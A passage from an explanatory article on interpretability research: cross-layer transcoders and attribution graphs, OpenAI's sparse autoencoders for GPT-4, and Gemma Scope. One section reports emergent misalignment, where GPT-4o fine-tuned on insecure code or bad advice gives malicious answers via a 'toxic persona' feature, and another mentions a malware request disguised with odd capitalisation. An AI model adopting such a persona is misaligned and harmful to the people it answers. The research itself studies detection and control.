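and the predicted MLP output is a sum over that layer's features and all earlier ones:

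$$\hat{\mathbf{y}}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell'\to\ell}\,\mathbf{a}^{\ell'}$$

JumpReLU sets a value to zero if it is below a learned threshold and otherwise leaves it unchanged. Training minimizes the squared prediction error, summed over all layers, plus a sparsity penalty based on the tanh function. Tanh levels off, so a strongly active feature adds little more to the penalty than a moderately active one. Tanh had made features harder to interpret in 2024, but combined with JumpReLU it gave a slightly better balance of error and sparsity than the alternatives.

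Cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) help most when many layers of a model amplify the same concept. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders, one per layer, showed a seven-step chain of features that all represented Copenhagen. The CLT represented the whole chain with features in layer 1, which made the diagram much easier to read. But some of the Copenhagen features in the longer chain also activated a Denmark feature, and the two groups then reinforced each other, which the CLT's diagram did not show. If the original model works that way, the simpler diagram misrepresents its mechanism.

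### What depth costs

Suppose a model has $L$ layers and the transcoder has the same number of features in each. A feature in layer 1 needs a separate decoder vector for each of the $L$ layers it writes to, a feature in layer 2 needs $L-1$, and so on. The number of decoder blocks, each holding the decoder weights from one layer's features to one layer's output, is therefore

$$L + (L-1) + \cdots + 1 = \frac{L(L+1)}{2}$$

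A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) for an 18-layer model has 171 decoder blocks, compared with 18 for single-layer transcoders. Doubling the depth roughly quadruples the number of decoder blocks in a CLT. The 18-layer research model that Ameisen and colleagues studied alongside Haiku has no MLP in its first layer, so its CLT had 17 layers and 153 decoder blocks. Both designs also need one encoder block per layer, which brings the totals for the research model to 170 blocks for the CLT and 34 for single-layer transcoders. The CLT therefore has five times as many parameters. If a team fixes the total number of features rather than the number per layer, a deeper model gets fewer features per layer, and the number of parameters grows only in proportion to depth.

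Gemma 2 2B, an open Google model, has 26 layers and a 2,304-dimensional residual stream. Each feature in a CLT for this model needs one encoder vector and an average of 13.5 decoder vectors, so two million features would need about 67 billion parameters, around 25 times as many as the model itself. Ameisen and colleagues estimated that training such a CLT on a billion tokens would take 210 hours on one H100 GPU. They estimated that training a CLT with five million features for the 9-billion-parameter version, on three billion tokens, would take about 3,840 hours.

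A CLT also requires more communication between chips. As in 2024, the team divided the features among many chips. If each chip holds as many parameters as fit in its memory, it does the same amount of arithmetic per batch for a CLT as for a single-layer transcoder. But the chips must add up their partial predictions for every layer instead of one, so with $L$ layers they exchange $L$ times as much data. Ameisen and colleagues noted that this isn't obvious and advised other teams to spend more time optimizing network operations.

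The training data grows too, because a CLT needs the input and output of every MLP layer. Llama 3.2 1B, a small open model, has 16 layers and 2,048 dimensions. At two bytes per number, the activations for each token take up 16 × 2 × 2,048 × 2 bytes, or 131 kilobytes, so a billion tokens fill about 130 terabytes. Anthropic's largest Haiku run used about 16 billion tokens. Even if Haiku's activations were as small as Llama's, which is unlikely, storing them for that run would take about 2.1 petabytes.

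Anthropic shuffled these activations token by token and found that training without shuffling gave significantly worse results. *The Circuits Research Landscape* (Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), a joint review by people at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire, EleutherAI and Decode, later reported that leaving out the shuffle made training less stable but had minimal impact on the final result. Both findings may be right, because the review tested small models, and large batches can provide some of the same benefit as shuffling. A team working on a small model may therefore not need shuffling, one of the more resource-intensive pieces of engineering that Anthropic built.

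### From a prompt to a graph

Researchers can replace a model's MLP layers with the predictions of a trained CLT and run the result, which Ameisen and colleagues call a replacement model. With 10 million features, the replacement for the 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original in 50% of cases. They tested it only on tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so the figure for ordinary text would probably be higher.

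A replacement that is wrong half the time can't explain a particular answer, so the team makes two corrections for each prompt. First, it records the original model's attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones, and the divisors that layer normalization uses for rescaling, and holds both fixed. Second, at every layer and token, it adds the difference between the real MLP output and the predicted one as an error term. The corrected version gives exactly the same output as the original only because the error terms make up the difference, so the match isn't evidence that the features are right.

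Freezing these parts leaves the features' own thresholds as the only nonlinear steps. The input to any feature is then a plain sum of contributions from earlier features, the prompt's tokens and the error terms. The contribution of a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ is

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation. The weight $w_{s\to t}$ measures how far the vectors that the source writes, after passing through the frozen attention and the residual stream, line up with the target's encoder.

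For example, suppose a feature in layer 3 has an activation of 2.0 and the target is in layer 6. The source feature writes a vector to each of layers 3, 4 and 5. If the dot products of these vectors with the target's encoder are 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, the weight is 0.5 and the contribution is 1.0. If another feature contributes −0.4 and an error term contributes 0.3, the total is 0.9. This exceeds the target's threshold of 0.5, so the target activates at 0.9. The researcher can attribute 0.6 of that to the two features, while the 0.3 from the error term remains unexplained. The attributions in the Sonnet paper were approximations, because the real model's later layers are nonlinear.

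An attribution graph shows these contributions as arrows between nodes. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so the next step is pruning. The team takes the absolute size of each contribution and scales the arrows into each node to add up to 1. If $M$ is the resulting matrix, then $M^2$ gives the influence along two-step paths, $M^3$ along three-step paths, and so on. The total is

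$$B = M + M^2 + M^3 + \cdots = (I-M)^{-1} - I$$

The team keeps the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output. It then keeps the remaining arrows that account for about 98% of the influence among those left. This typically cuts the number of nodes tenfold and the number of arrows about 500-fold.

Hundreds of nodes often remain, and a person has to interpret them. Researchers use an interactive interface to look at text that activates each feature, label it, and group features that play the same role. For instance, when the 18-layer model completed a made-up acronym, it had three features for the word "digital" in different contexts, but only the word's first letter mattered. The team tried to automate the grouping but found no method that worked well enough.

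The diagram is a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, researchers suppress or strengthen a group of features in that model and check whether other features and the output change as the diagram predicts.

### Dallas, Texas, Austin

When Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", it answered "Austin". The graph contained two routes to this answer. In one, Haiku worked out the state and then the capital. "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, which combined with features for saying a capital to promote "Austin". The other route went more directly from Dallas to Austin, as expected if Haiku had memorized a link between the two cities.

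The team suppressed one group at a time. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but left "say a capital" almost unchanged, and Haiku named other state capitals. Suppressing "capital" weakened "say a capital" but not "Texas". When the team suppressed "say a capital", Haiku completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

In the most convincing test, the team identified a group of "California" features from a similar prompt about Oakland, then suppressed the "Texas" features on the Dallas prompt and activated the "California" ones. Haiku answered "Sacramento", which a memorized link between Dallas and Austin can't explain. Swapping in places that weren't US states also worked, though some of them needed a stronger intervention.

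In the Sonnet paper's Kobe Bryant example, the team had to infer the order of the steps from the features' meanings. The newer method gives the order and a way to check each link. The checks are fairly coarse, however. Ameisen and colleagues generally adjusted whole groups of features, held attention fixed, and used whichever range of layers had the largest effect. Part of the agreement between the checks and the graph was also automatic, because the procedure fixes activations up to a chosen layer, so direct effects before that layer have to match the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore relied most on changes in what Haiku wrote.

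### How much the graphs explained

The table gives figures for the largest CLT the team trained on each model. The reconstruction error is normalized, so 0% would mean a perfect prediction of the MLP outputs.

| | 18-layer research model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Features, all layers | 10 million | 30 million |
| Training tokens | about 3 billion | about 16 billion |
| L0 | 88 | 235 |
| Reconstruction error | about 11.5% | 21.7% |

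Lindsey and colleagues said the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even in those cases they had found only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. One of their best-known results is that Haiku sometimes picks a rhyming word before it begins a line of poetry, but they found features for the planned word in only about half the poems they examined. In its announcement, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Anthropic estimated that a person needed a few hours to understand the circuits for a prompt of just tens of words.

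Attention caused many of the failures. In a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later repeats the word "Aunt", a model can predict "Sally" by attending to the word that followed the earlier "Aunt". The graph showed that the prediction came from the earlier "Sally" but not why the model attended to it, which is the whole mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues noted that older methods could explain this case. Similarly, for multiple-choice questions, the graph traced the answer "B" to a feature active on the correct option but did not show how the model had identified that option.

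Other graphs failed because the CLT had missed too much of the model's computation. Haiku refused a request for malware disguised with erratic capital letters, but nearly all the nodes on the disguised words were error terms, so researchers could not trace where the refusal came from.

Larger dictionaries helped with this problem by reducing the error, and their features also scored higher on automated tests of interpretability. But they made feature splitting worse. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them, but found none. In the smallest CLT, with 300,000 features, one feature was active on six of the prompts. In the largest, almost half of the "during" features were active on only one. As the dictionary grows, a researcher who wants a single "say during" step in the diagram has to group more features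 by hand.

Larger dictionaries did not make the graphs more faithful to the original model either. Ameisen and colleagues made the same small changes in the original model and the corrected replacement model and compared the effects. One layer later, the directions of the two effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match. The differences compounded with each layer, and the sizes of the effects diverged more with larger dictionaries.

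The team made less progress on interference weights. It wanted a map of how features affect each other on any text, but many of the strongest connections made no sense. For example, a feature for saying the name of a game had strong links to features for peptides and car design. Favouring pairs of features that are often active together removed many of these links, but it also promoted some connections that had been extremely weak. This method could not properly handle features that suppress each other, because they are rarely active together. On two-digit addition, where the team could limit its analysis to the features involved, most of the connections were interpretable. For most other behaviour, it still had to study one prompt at a time.

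### Who did the work

The two papers have the same 27 authors and list the same eight as main contributors: Emmanuel Ameisen, Jack Lindsey, Adam Pearce, Wes Gurnee, Nicholas Turner, Brian Chen, Craig Citro and Joshua Batson. Lindsey is the lead contributor to the biology paper, Ameisen is the first author of the methods paper, and Batson is the corresponding author of both. Olah is an author but not one of the eight.

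The table compares these authors with those of the Sonnet paper, sorted by the kind of work they did in 2024.

| Work on the Sonnet paper | Authors in 2024 | Authors again in 2025 | Main contributors in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure only | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Infrastructure and analysis | 10 | 10 | 6 |
| Analysis only | 10 | 3 | 1 |
| Neither | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Not an author | – | 9 | 1 |

All ten people who had done both kinds of work returned, and six of them became main contributors. (Turner's infrastructure work in 2024 had been minor.) This makes sense because someone who finds a confusing graph while tracing circuits has to work out whether the model is strange, the CLT is missing something or the software has a bug, and it helps to know all three. The low number of returning analysts means less, because some of them probably worked on other teams.

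Templeton, Conerly and Marcus, the first three authors of the Sonnet paper, are not among the eight. They were core contributors to the crosscoder note, so they helped develop the kind of dictionary that everyone else then used. By 2025 the dictionary, which had been the main result in 2024, was closer to a tool.

Ameisen and colleagues list contributions under separate headings for methodology, infrastructure and tooling, the interactive graph interface, case studies, writing, and support and leadership. Researchers needed the interface to read the graphs. Pearce and Chen, who had built the interface for browsing features in 2024, were both main contributors. Outside the team, Anthropic's Pretraining and Finetuning teams trained both models, including the 18-layer one made for research, and its Systems team supported the computing cluster.

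Eight people did most of the work on this project, and many others supplied the infrastructure. At least five of the eight had substantial experience of both building tools and studying features, so the project is poorly described as a few leads directing many engineers.

### Open tools and outside tests

On 29 May 2025, Anthropic released an open-source version of the method. According to Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), participants in the Anthropic Fellows program, which supports outside researchers, led the project in collaboration with Decode Research, which runs the interpretability website Neuronpedia. *circuit-tracer* (2025) describes the software and has only four authors: Michael Hanna of the University of Amsterdam, Mateusz Piotrowski, Lindsey and Ameisen.

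Such a small group could do this partly because it already had a published method, Anthropic's graph interface and, for Gemma 2 2B, single-layer transcoders that Google DeepMind had trained. Support for CLTs came later. Hanna and colleagues tested the library on models with up to 14 billion parameters. Anyone could also make graphs on Neuronpedia without running a model, and users had generated more than 7,000 by the time of the joint review.

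Outside researchers reproduced many of the findings. Gemma 2 2B also activated "Texas" features as a step between Dallas and Austin, alongside a shortcut. *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* tested Goodfire's own version of the method on a behaviour that other researchers had already explained by different means. Given a prompt about a war that lasted from 1711 to "17", GPT-2 predicts a number above 11. Goodfire's CLT had sensible features for this, including one that is active only when the starting year ends in a number close to 11. It also had a feature that promotes even numbers after odd ones, which doesn't help with the task. The features were narrower than the mechanism in the earlier explanation, and Goodfire's researchers suggested studying many prompts together for a more general explanation.

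The reviewers also checked whether CLTs were worth the resources they require. On GPT-2, CLTs generally beat single-layer transcoders with the same number of parameters, but not dramatically. The reviewers then trained a set of single-layer transcoders to match the original model's output more closely, which cut the KL divergence between the two sets of predictions from 0.33 to 0.20. But the share of the graph's influence that came from features and input tokens instead of error terms fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705, so a replacement that behaves more like the original does not necessarily explain it better.

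A more serious criticism in the review concerns addition. For 36 + 59, Haiku's graph had one route that estimated the rough size of the answer and another that worked out its last digit, using features such as "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9". The interventions mostly supported this. When the team suppressed the features for the final 6, Haiku answered 98 instead of 95, so only the ones digit changed. But other researchers have found evidence that language models arrange numbers along a helix and add them by something like trigonometry. The graphs show many separate lookup rules instead of the helix. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues concluded that transcoders can "shatter" such structures, because training rewards them for preserving information but not its geometry. A graph can therefore describe each sum correctly but miss the method the sums share.

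Google DeepMind wrote its own CLT training code and later trained multi-layer models for Gemma 3. By 2026, Neuronpedia offered graphs from OpenMOSS, an open research group, in which sparse features also replace the attention layers. These graphs trace why a model attends to one token over another.

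## OpenAI, 2024: a sparse autoencoder for GPT-4

In June 2024, a few weeks after Anthropic's Sonnet paper, OpenAI published a dictionary of 16 million features for GPT-4, mostly the work of four people. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024, *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*) trained it on activations for 40 billion tokens, taken from a layer five sixths of the way through the model. They largely fixed the problem of dead features, which had troubled Anthropic.

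### Keeping the k largest

With an L1 penalty, a team picks a penalty strength, trains the SAE and only then finds out how many features are active on a typical token. Gao and colleagues dropped the penalty, which also causes shrinkage. Their encoder scores every feature, keeps the $k$ largest scores and sets the rest to zero:

$$\mathbf{z} = \text{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{b})\big)$$

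Here $\mathbf{b}$ is the decoder's constant, which the encoder subtracts first. Training minimizes only the reconstruction error. L0 equals $k$ by construction, so researchers can compare two dictionaries at exactly the same sparsity.

In the earlier six-feature example, TopK with $k$ = 2 keeps features 3 and 4, at 1.0 and 2.0, as ReLU did. But raising feature 3 to 1.1, which the L1 penalty discouraged, now cuts the loss from 0.01 to zero, so training makes that change.

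To check for shrinkage in real SAEs, the team froze the decoders and searched for the activations that gave the best reconstruction. These were larger on average than the encoder's own activations for ReLU SAEs, as expected from shrinkage, but not for TopK SAEs. Using the optimized activations closed only part of the gap between the two methods, so TopK must have some other advantage.

The idea dates from a 2013 paper by Makhzani and Frey, and Gabriel Goh suggested it to the team. Gao and colleagues acknowledge one obvious weakness, which is that every token gets exactly $k$ features, however simple or complicated the text is at that point. Other researchers adopted the method anyway, and *Llama Scope* (2024), a set of SAEs for the open model Llama-3.1-8B, used it within months.

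### Reviving dead features

A feature that is never among the $k$ largest has no effect on the reconstruction, so training does not change it and it stays dead. In the team's tests, up to 90% of features died when nothing prevented it.

Gao and colleagues found two remedies. One was to start each feature with its encoder and decoder pointing in the same direction. The other was to give dead features a job. Whatever the live features fail to reconstruct is the error $\mathbf{e} = \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}$. The team took the dead features with the highest scores, typically 512 of them, and trained them to reconstruct that error:

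$$\mathcal{L} = \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2 + \tfrac{1}{32}\,\|\mathbf{e} - \hat{\mathbf{e}}\|^2$$

where $\hat{\mathbf{e}}$ is the dead features' attempt. This auxiliary loss pulls them towards something the dictionary is missing, and it adds only about 10% to the computation.

In the 16-million-feature dictionary, 7% of features were dead, leaving about 15 million live ones. By the same test, Anthropic's largest dictionary had about 12 million live features out of 34 million, so OpenAI got more live features from a dictionary about half the size. The models and layers differ, though, and a live feature isn't necessarily a good one. When Gao and colleagues looked at random activations of the GPT-4 features, a large fraction did not yet fit a single concept well enough.

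### Scaling laws with a floor

Anthropic had fitted its scaling laws to the lowest loss for each computing budget. Gao and colleagues did this too, but called it "arguably unprincipled" for SAEs. Researchers want an SAE's features rather than its reconstructions, and a larger dictionary can reach a lower error just because it has more directions available.

Gao and colleagues also trained dictionaries until the error stopped falling. For GPT-4, the number of tokens needed grew roughly as $n^{0.65}$, where $n$ is the number of features. Computation is proportional to features times tokens, so it grows roughly as $n^{1.65}$, and ten times as many features need about 45 times as much computation. OpenAI guessed in its announcement, *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024), that a full map of a frontier model might need billions or trillions of features. On this trend, training a dictionary of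 one billion features to convergence would take roughly 900 times as much computation as training one with 16 million. That estimate is probably too low, since Gao and colleagues point out that the trend has to break eventually, or each feature would see fewer and fewer useful examples.

The final error depended on both $n$ and $k$:

$$L(n,k) = e^{\,\alpha + \beta_k \ln k + \beta_n \ln n + \gamma \ln k \,\ln n} + e^{\,\zeta + \eta \ln k}$$

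Only the first term depends on the number of features, $n$, and it falls as $n$ grows. With the team's fitted values and $k$ = 32, doubling $n$ cuts the first term by about 11%. The second term stays at about 0.20, where 1 is the error from always guessing the average activation. If the fit holds, no dictionary with 32 active features per token will explain more than about 80% of the variance in that layer of GPT-4.

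Gao and colleagues had not expected a floor on reconstruction error, because a big enough dictionary can in principle reconstruct anything. They suggest that part of the activations may be unstructured noise, in which case failing to reconstruct it would do little harm. They also suggest that the activations may contain other kinds of structure that SAEs capture badly. That would be a much more serious problem, because a bigger dictionary might not fix it.

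### Sparse kernels and 512 shards

The team split the largest dictionary into 512 shards of around 32,000 features each and spread them across GPUs. TopK makes this harder than ReLU does, because whether a feature is in the top $k$ depends on the scores on every other GPU. With ReLU, each GPU can compute which of its features are active without data from the others. With TopK, the GPUs have to exchange their best candidates, so the team capped how many each shard could send to limit the traffic. It also trained on batches of 131,072 tokens, where earlier projects had typically used 2,048 or 4,096, because large batches reduce the overhead of splitting the work.

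Skipping multiplications by zero also reduced computation. The standard GPU programs for matrix multiplication, called kernels, process a zero like any other number. If 128 of 16 million features are active on a token, an ordinary decoder still multiplies all 16 million directions by their activations. Leo Gao worked on kernels that fetch only the active features' directions.

A training step has six large operations: scoring the features, reconstructing the activation, and four calculations of how the weights and other values should change. The sparse kernels, plus an algebraic shortcut for one of the gradients, greatly reduce the computation needed for five of them. The scoring step still takes a lot of computation because the SAE has to score every feature to find the largest. The theoretical limit is therefore a sixfold saving in computation. With all the systems improvements combined,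 the code could run ten times as fast as a naive version at the largest sizes.

### Four ways to measure a dictionary

Anthropic had listed its inability to evaluate dictionaries as a main limitation. Gao and colleagues proposed four measures besides the reconstruction error.

The first is how much worse the language model predicts text when the SAE's reconstruction replaces its real activations. The 16-million-feature dictionary scored 98.2% on the usual version of this measure. But that version compares the result with setting the activations to zero, which damages the model so badly that even a poor reconstruction looks good. Gao and colleagues instead estimated how much compute it would take to train a model that predicts text as well as GPT-4 does with the reconstruction. They got 10% of the compute used to pretrain GPT-4. Much of what separates GPT-4 from a weaker model could be in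 the part of the activations that the dictionary misses.

For the second measure, the team collected 61 classification tasks, such as identifying a text's language or sentiment, and checked how well the single best feature did on each. This takes little computation, but it assumes that researchers already know which concepts a good dictionary should contain.

The third tests explanations for both recall and precision. Suppose a feature activates on "stop" only in the phrases "don't stop" and "can't stop". The explanation "activates on 'stop'" covers every case, so earlier automated scoring would rate it highly. But it also predicts many activations that never happen. Checking for these false positives with GPT-4 was too expensive, so the team used a simpler program that can only describe short patterns of tokens.

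The last measure is how many of the model's output scores change when researchers switch a feature off. For SAEs on GPT-2 small, the effective share was 10 to 14%, compared with 60% for switching off a single dimension of the residual stream.

Larger dictionaries generally did better on all four measures. Up to a point, raising $k$ helped with the classification tasks and made the effects of switching features off more concentrated, but it also made features harder to explain. The paper's results for the third and fourth measures come from GPT-2 small, so they are weak evidence about the GPT-4 dictionary.

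### Nine authors, four builders

Gao wrote the training code, worked on the kernels and parallelism, ran most of the scaling experiments and designed the classification measure. Tom Dupré la Tour studied shrinkage and trained the other kinds of SAE for comparison. Henk Tillman worked on collecting activations and explaining features. Jeffrey Wu managed the core researchers and also studied the effects of switching features off and wrote the code for the feature-browsing website.

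Of the other five authors, Goh suggested TopK, Alec Radford suggested including a floor in the scaling laws, and Rajan Troll advised on optimization and systems. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike led the larger group that included the team.

OpenAI's project had more advisers and leaders than builders, and the person who wrote the kernels also chose many of the experiments, so it doesn't fit the picture of a few leads directing many engineers well. This doesn't show that Anthropic's 26 authors were too many, because Anthropic's project also included steering and a long study of safety-relevant features. OpenAI's team could also borrow from Anthropic's published training methods, and it thanked several colleagues for help with activation loading and an early visualizer. Still, a handful of people who were good at both research and systems engineering could train a dictionary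 on a frontier model.

### The end of Superalignment

The four builders belonged to the interpretability team within Superalignment, OpenAI's group for controlling AI systems much more capable than people. According to Quartz, OpenAI announced the group in July 2023 with Sutskever and Leike in charge. Earlier that year, Gao, Tillman, Wu, Steven Bills and others had used GPT-4 to write explanations of the neurons in GPT-2.

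OpenAI publicly promised its Superalignment team 20% of its computing resources, as Lawfare recounts, but Fortune (2024) reported that it never kept the promise. Gao and colleagues write that "compute constraints" stopped them from training the 16-million-feature dictionary to convergence. They don't connect this with the promise, and a run of that size might have been short of compute even if OpenAI had kept it.

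Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024. OpenAI then dissolved the group and, as Fortune reported at the time, folded its work into other research. The SAE paper came out about three weeks later, with thanks to David Farhi for supporting the project after the two leaders left. Leike joined Anthropic, and Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence. By August, Fortune had listed Wu and Bills among a larger group of safety researchers who had also left.

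OpenAI's interpretability work continued, and Gao, Dupré la Tour and Tillman all published from there in 2025. Dan Mossing, a former neuroscientist who had worked on the 2023 neuron project, now leads the team, according to a profile on the site of MATS, a mentoring programme for AI safety researchers. OpenAI has published no staffing figures for the team, so outsiders can't tell whether it shrank. OpenAI has advertised for a researcher with a strong engineering background to develop and carry out a research plan, which sounds a lot like how the four had worked.

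### Smaller dictionaries, put to use

OpenAI continued to use dictionary learning regularly, but the team stopped pursuing larger dictionaries in its published work. The SAEs it described in 2025 had between half a million and about two million features, far fewer than the 16 million of 2024. The papers' focus also shifted from how to train dictionaries to what they are useful for.

Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, tested whether SAEs help to detect things like harassment, violence or wrong answers. The usual method is a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's activations with labelled examples. On GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, a probe trained on the features of a 512,000-feature SAE did better than one trained on the raw activations. Probes did better still when the researchers asked the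 model directly whether the passage contained, say, violence, and trained the probe on the activations that the question produced. This takes extra computation for every passage, and Tillman and Mossing recommend SAE probes only for those who can't spare it.

The most successful use came in June 2025. Other researchers had found that if they trained GPT-4o further on insecure code, it started giving malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, got the same effect from bad advice on health, law or car maintenance, and used an SAE to look for the cause:

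1. They ran GPT-4o on 44 prompts before and after the extra training, and ranked 2.1 million features by how much their average activation rose.
2. They steered the model with each of the top 1,000 and kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly.
3. They read the texts on which those ten were most active.

The strongest feature activates on quotations from morally questionable characters, so Wang and colleagues called it the "toxic persona" feature. Turning it up made the original GPT-4o malicious, and turning it down suppressed the malice in the retrained models. Several of the other features related to sarcasm. Wang and colleagues think that GPT-4o learned many such characters in pretraining, and that training on bad advice makes it act like one of them because such a character would give bad advice.

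The feature also gave an early warning. Its activation rose when only 5% of the training examples were bad, while the misalignment score was still zero. The misalignment test first detected a problem when 25% of the examples were bad for health advice, and 75% for code.

Wang and colleagues wrote that the project had made them more optimistic about SAEs, and that they had progressed faster than with simpler methods. They also said it was an easy case, because they already knew what the bad behaviour was, could reproduce it at will, and had the model from just before it appeared. They noted that Soligo and colleagues had found a direction that controls the behaviour in a smaller model without an SAE, by subtracting average activations on good answers from those on bad ones. The SAE added a readable list of candidate directions, including the sarcastic ones.

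Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, then removed the need for a "before" model when choosing which features to test. They took good and bad answers that one model gave to the same prompts, and used attribution to estimate which features had pushed it towards the bad ones. Attribution found more features that could steer the behaviour than ranking by activation did. They were surprised that the same "provocative" feature ranked first for both emergent misalignment and undue agreement with a user's beliefs.

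*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), which studied several models, also found that bad training data strengthens features for sarcasm, manipulation and role-play. But most of the features with the largest changes had no obvious connection to alignment, so someone still had to sort through them by hand.

### Sparse weights instead of sparse features

Gao was also part of a team of six that trained new models whose computations were less likely to become tangled, instead of trying to untangle a finished model. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) objects that diagrams built from dictionary features hide complicated computations that nobody fully understands. Such a diagram may also partly reflect the researchers' choice of dictionary. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits*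 (2025) calls the team's approach "a very ambitious bet".

The method resembles TopK but applies to the model's own weights. After each training step, it keeps the largest weights in every matrix and sets the others to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so each neuron connects to few others.

The team trained these models on Python code and wrote 20 simple tasks for them. For each task, it searched for the smallest circuit that could still do the job, replacing the rest of the model with its average activations. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

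One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, and the circuit for this has just nine connections. An early neuron detects any opening quotation mark, and a second neuron indicates whether the mark is single or double. Ten layers later, an attention head uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second signal to the end of the string.

Another circuit counts how deeply a Python list is nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over the whole text. If that explanation is right, a long list should lower the average and make the model close too few brackets. The model did make this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar capability. This is stronger evidence than most interpretability work offers, because the explanation predicted a failure that nobody had been looking for. However, the team chose circuits that seemed simple, and each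 took a researcher about a day.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect the method ever to produce a frontier model. They hope to reach about the level of GPT-3, or to train a sparse model alongside an existing one with "bridges" that translate between the two sets of activations. Each bridge is a kind of SAE, so this approach still uses dictionary learning. In early tests on small models, changing the sparse model's quotation-mark signal and translating the change across the bridge made the ordinary model switch quotation marks too.

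OpenAI released the sparse models, and other researchers have since studied whether single weights in them have a meaning. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights do, a far larger fraction than in ordinary models.

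## Google DeepMind, 2024 to 2025: Gemma Scope and Gemma Scope 2

Anthropic and OpenAI each trained their largest dictionaries of 2024 on one layer of a commercial model whose internals outsiders could not access. Google DeepMind's interpretability team trained smaller dictionaries on every layer of two open models, Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, and released them publicly in July 2024. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) reports more than 400 SAEs in the main release, with over 30 million features in total, compared with 34 million in Anthropic's largest Sonnet dictionary alone.

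### Why every layer, and why for free

An SAE on one layer shows which concepts a model represents there. To follow how the model gets from one concept to the next, a researcher needs dictionaries throughout the model. Other researchers had already traced circuits of SAE features in small models, and Lieberum and colleagues wanted to make this possible in larger ones, to study, for example, what happens while a model writes out its reasoning. Anthropic published its attribution graphs eight months after Gemma Scope, and Hanna and colleagues' open-source version used Gemma Scope's transcoders.

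The argument for giving the dictionaries away was mostly about cost. Anyone can compute a steering vector from a few prompts, but training a full set of SAEs was too expensive for most researchers outside industry. Many existing SAEs for modern models were also for proprietary models, so outsiders couldn't build on them. If one lab trains a full set for an open model, other researchers can build on it. Google also stood to gain. In the announcement, *Gemma Scope* (2024), the Google DeepMind team wrote that it hoped to make Gemma 2 "the best model family for open mechanistic interpretability research".

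The release came with a list of open problems by Neel Nanda, who had replicated Anthropic's 2023 results and now leads the Google DeepMind team. Some of the problems are about the method itself, including whether SAEs find a model's true concepts at all and how they compare with fair baselines on practical tasks.

### A small team that built its own tools

In April 2024, Google DeepMind's team named scaling and the basic science of SAEs as its two main goals. It published its early results, including failures, as a set of short pieces that one or two people could write. Arthur Conmy and Nanda found that a single "anger" feature steered GPT-2 XL better than an existing anger vector, but they got mixed results for weddings. Lewis Smith replaced the encoders of trained SAEs with a slower search for choosing the active features. He found that SAEs trained with a higher L0 learned better dictionaries,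 even for later use with only a few features per token.

The same people built Gemma Scope three months later. Tom Lieberum and Vikrant Varma designed the training code, with help from Conmy. Lieberum also ran the evaluations and led the work on fast data loading, to which Varma and Smith contributed. Senthooran Rajamanoharan developed the new type of SAE and led the training. Conmy trained the transcoders and handled the open-sourcing, and Smith wrote the tutorial.

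János Kramár wrote much of the underlying interpretability code, including Mishax, a tool that inserts the extra lines researchers need in a model's code to record activations. Other teams own the model's code and keep changing it, so a private copy soon goes out of date. Google DeepMind explained in April that the interpretability team instead kept a list of small before-and-after edits and applied them whenever the program ran, leaving the original files unchanged. This let the team adapt quickly to new Gemma models. The team released Mishax with help from Nicolas Sonnerat.

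Gemma Scope has ten authors. Google DeepMind's announcement credits eight with the work and describes the other two, Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan, as advisers. A later research update by Smith and colleagues also lists eight names, including Shah's, so the team seems to have stayed at about that size. It was less than half the size of Anthropic's team in 2024, and nearly all its members wrote code for the release, so "a few leads directing many engineers" doesn't describe it well. Nanda also works with many people outside the company. According to MATS's profile *Neel Nanda*, he has mentored about 50 researchers through its programme, and many of them probably find open tools for open models useful.

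### JumpReLU

An SAE's encoder has to determine which features are present and how strong they are. ReLU does both with a single cut-off at zero, so it lets through the slightly positive scores that a feature often gets when its concept is absent. Training can remove these false positives by lowering all of the feature's scores, but then the scores are too low when the concept is present.

JumpReLU separates the two decisions by giving each feature its own learned threshold. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, trained SAEs of this kind with a penalty on the number of active features itself:

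$$\mathcal{L} = \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2 + \lambda\,\|\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x})\|_0$$

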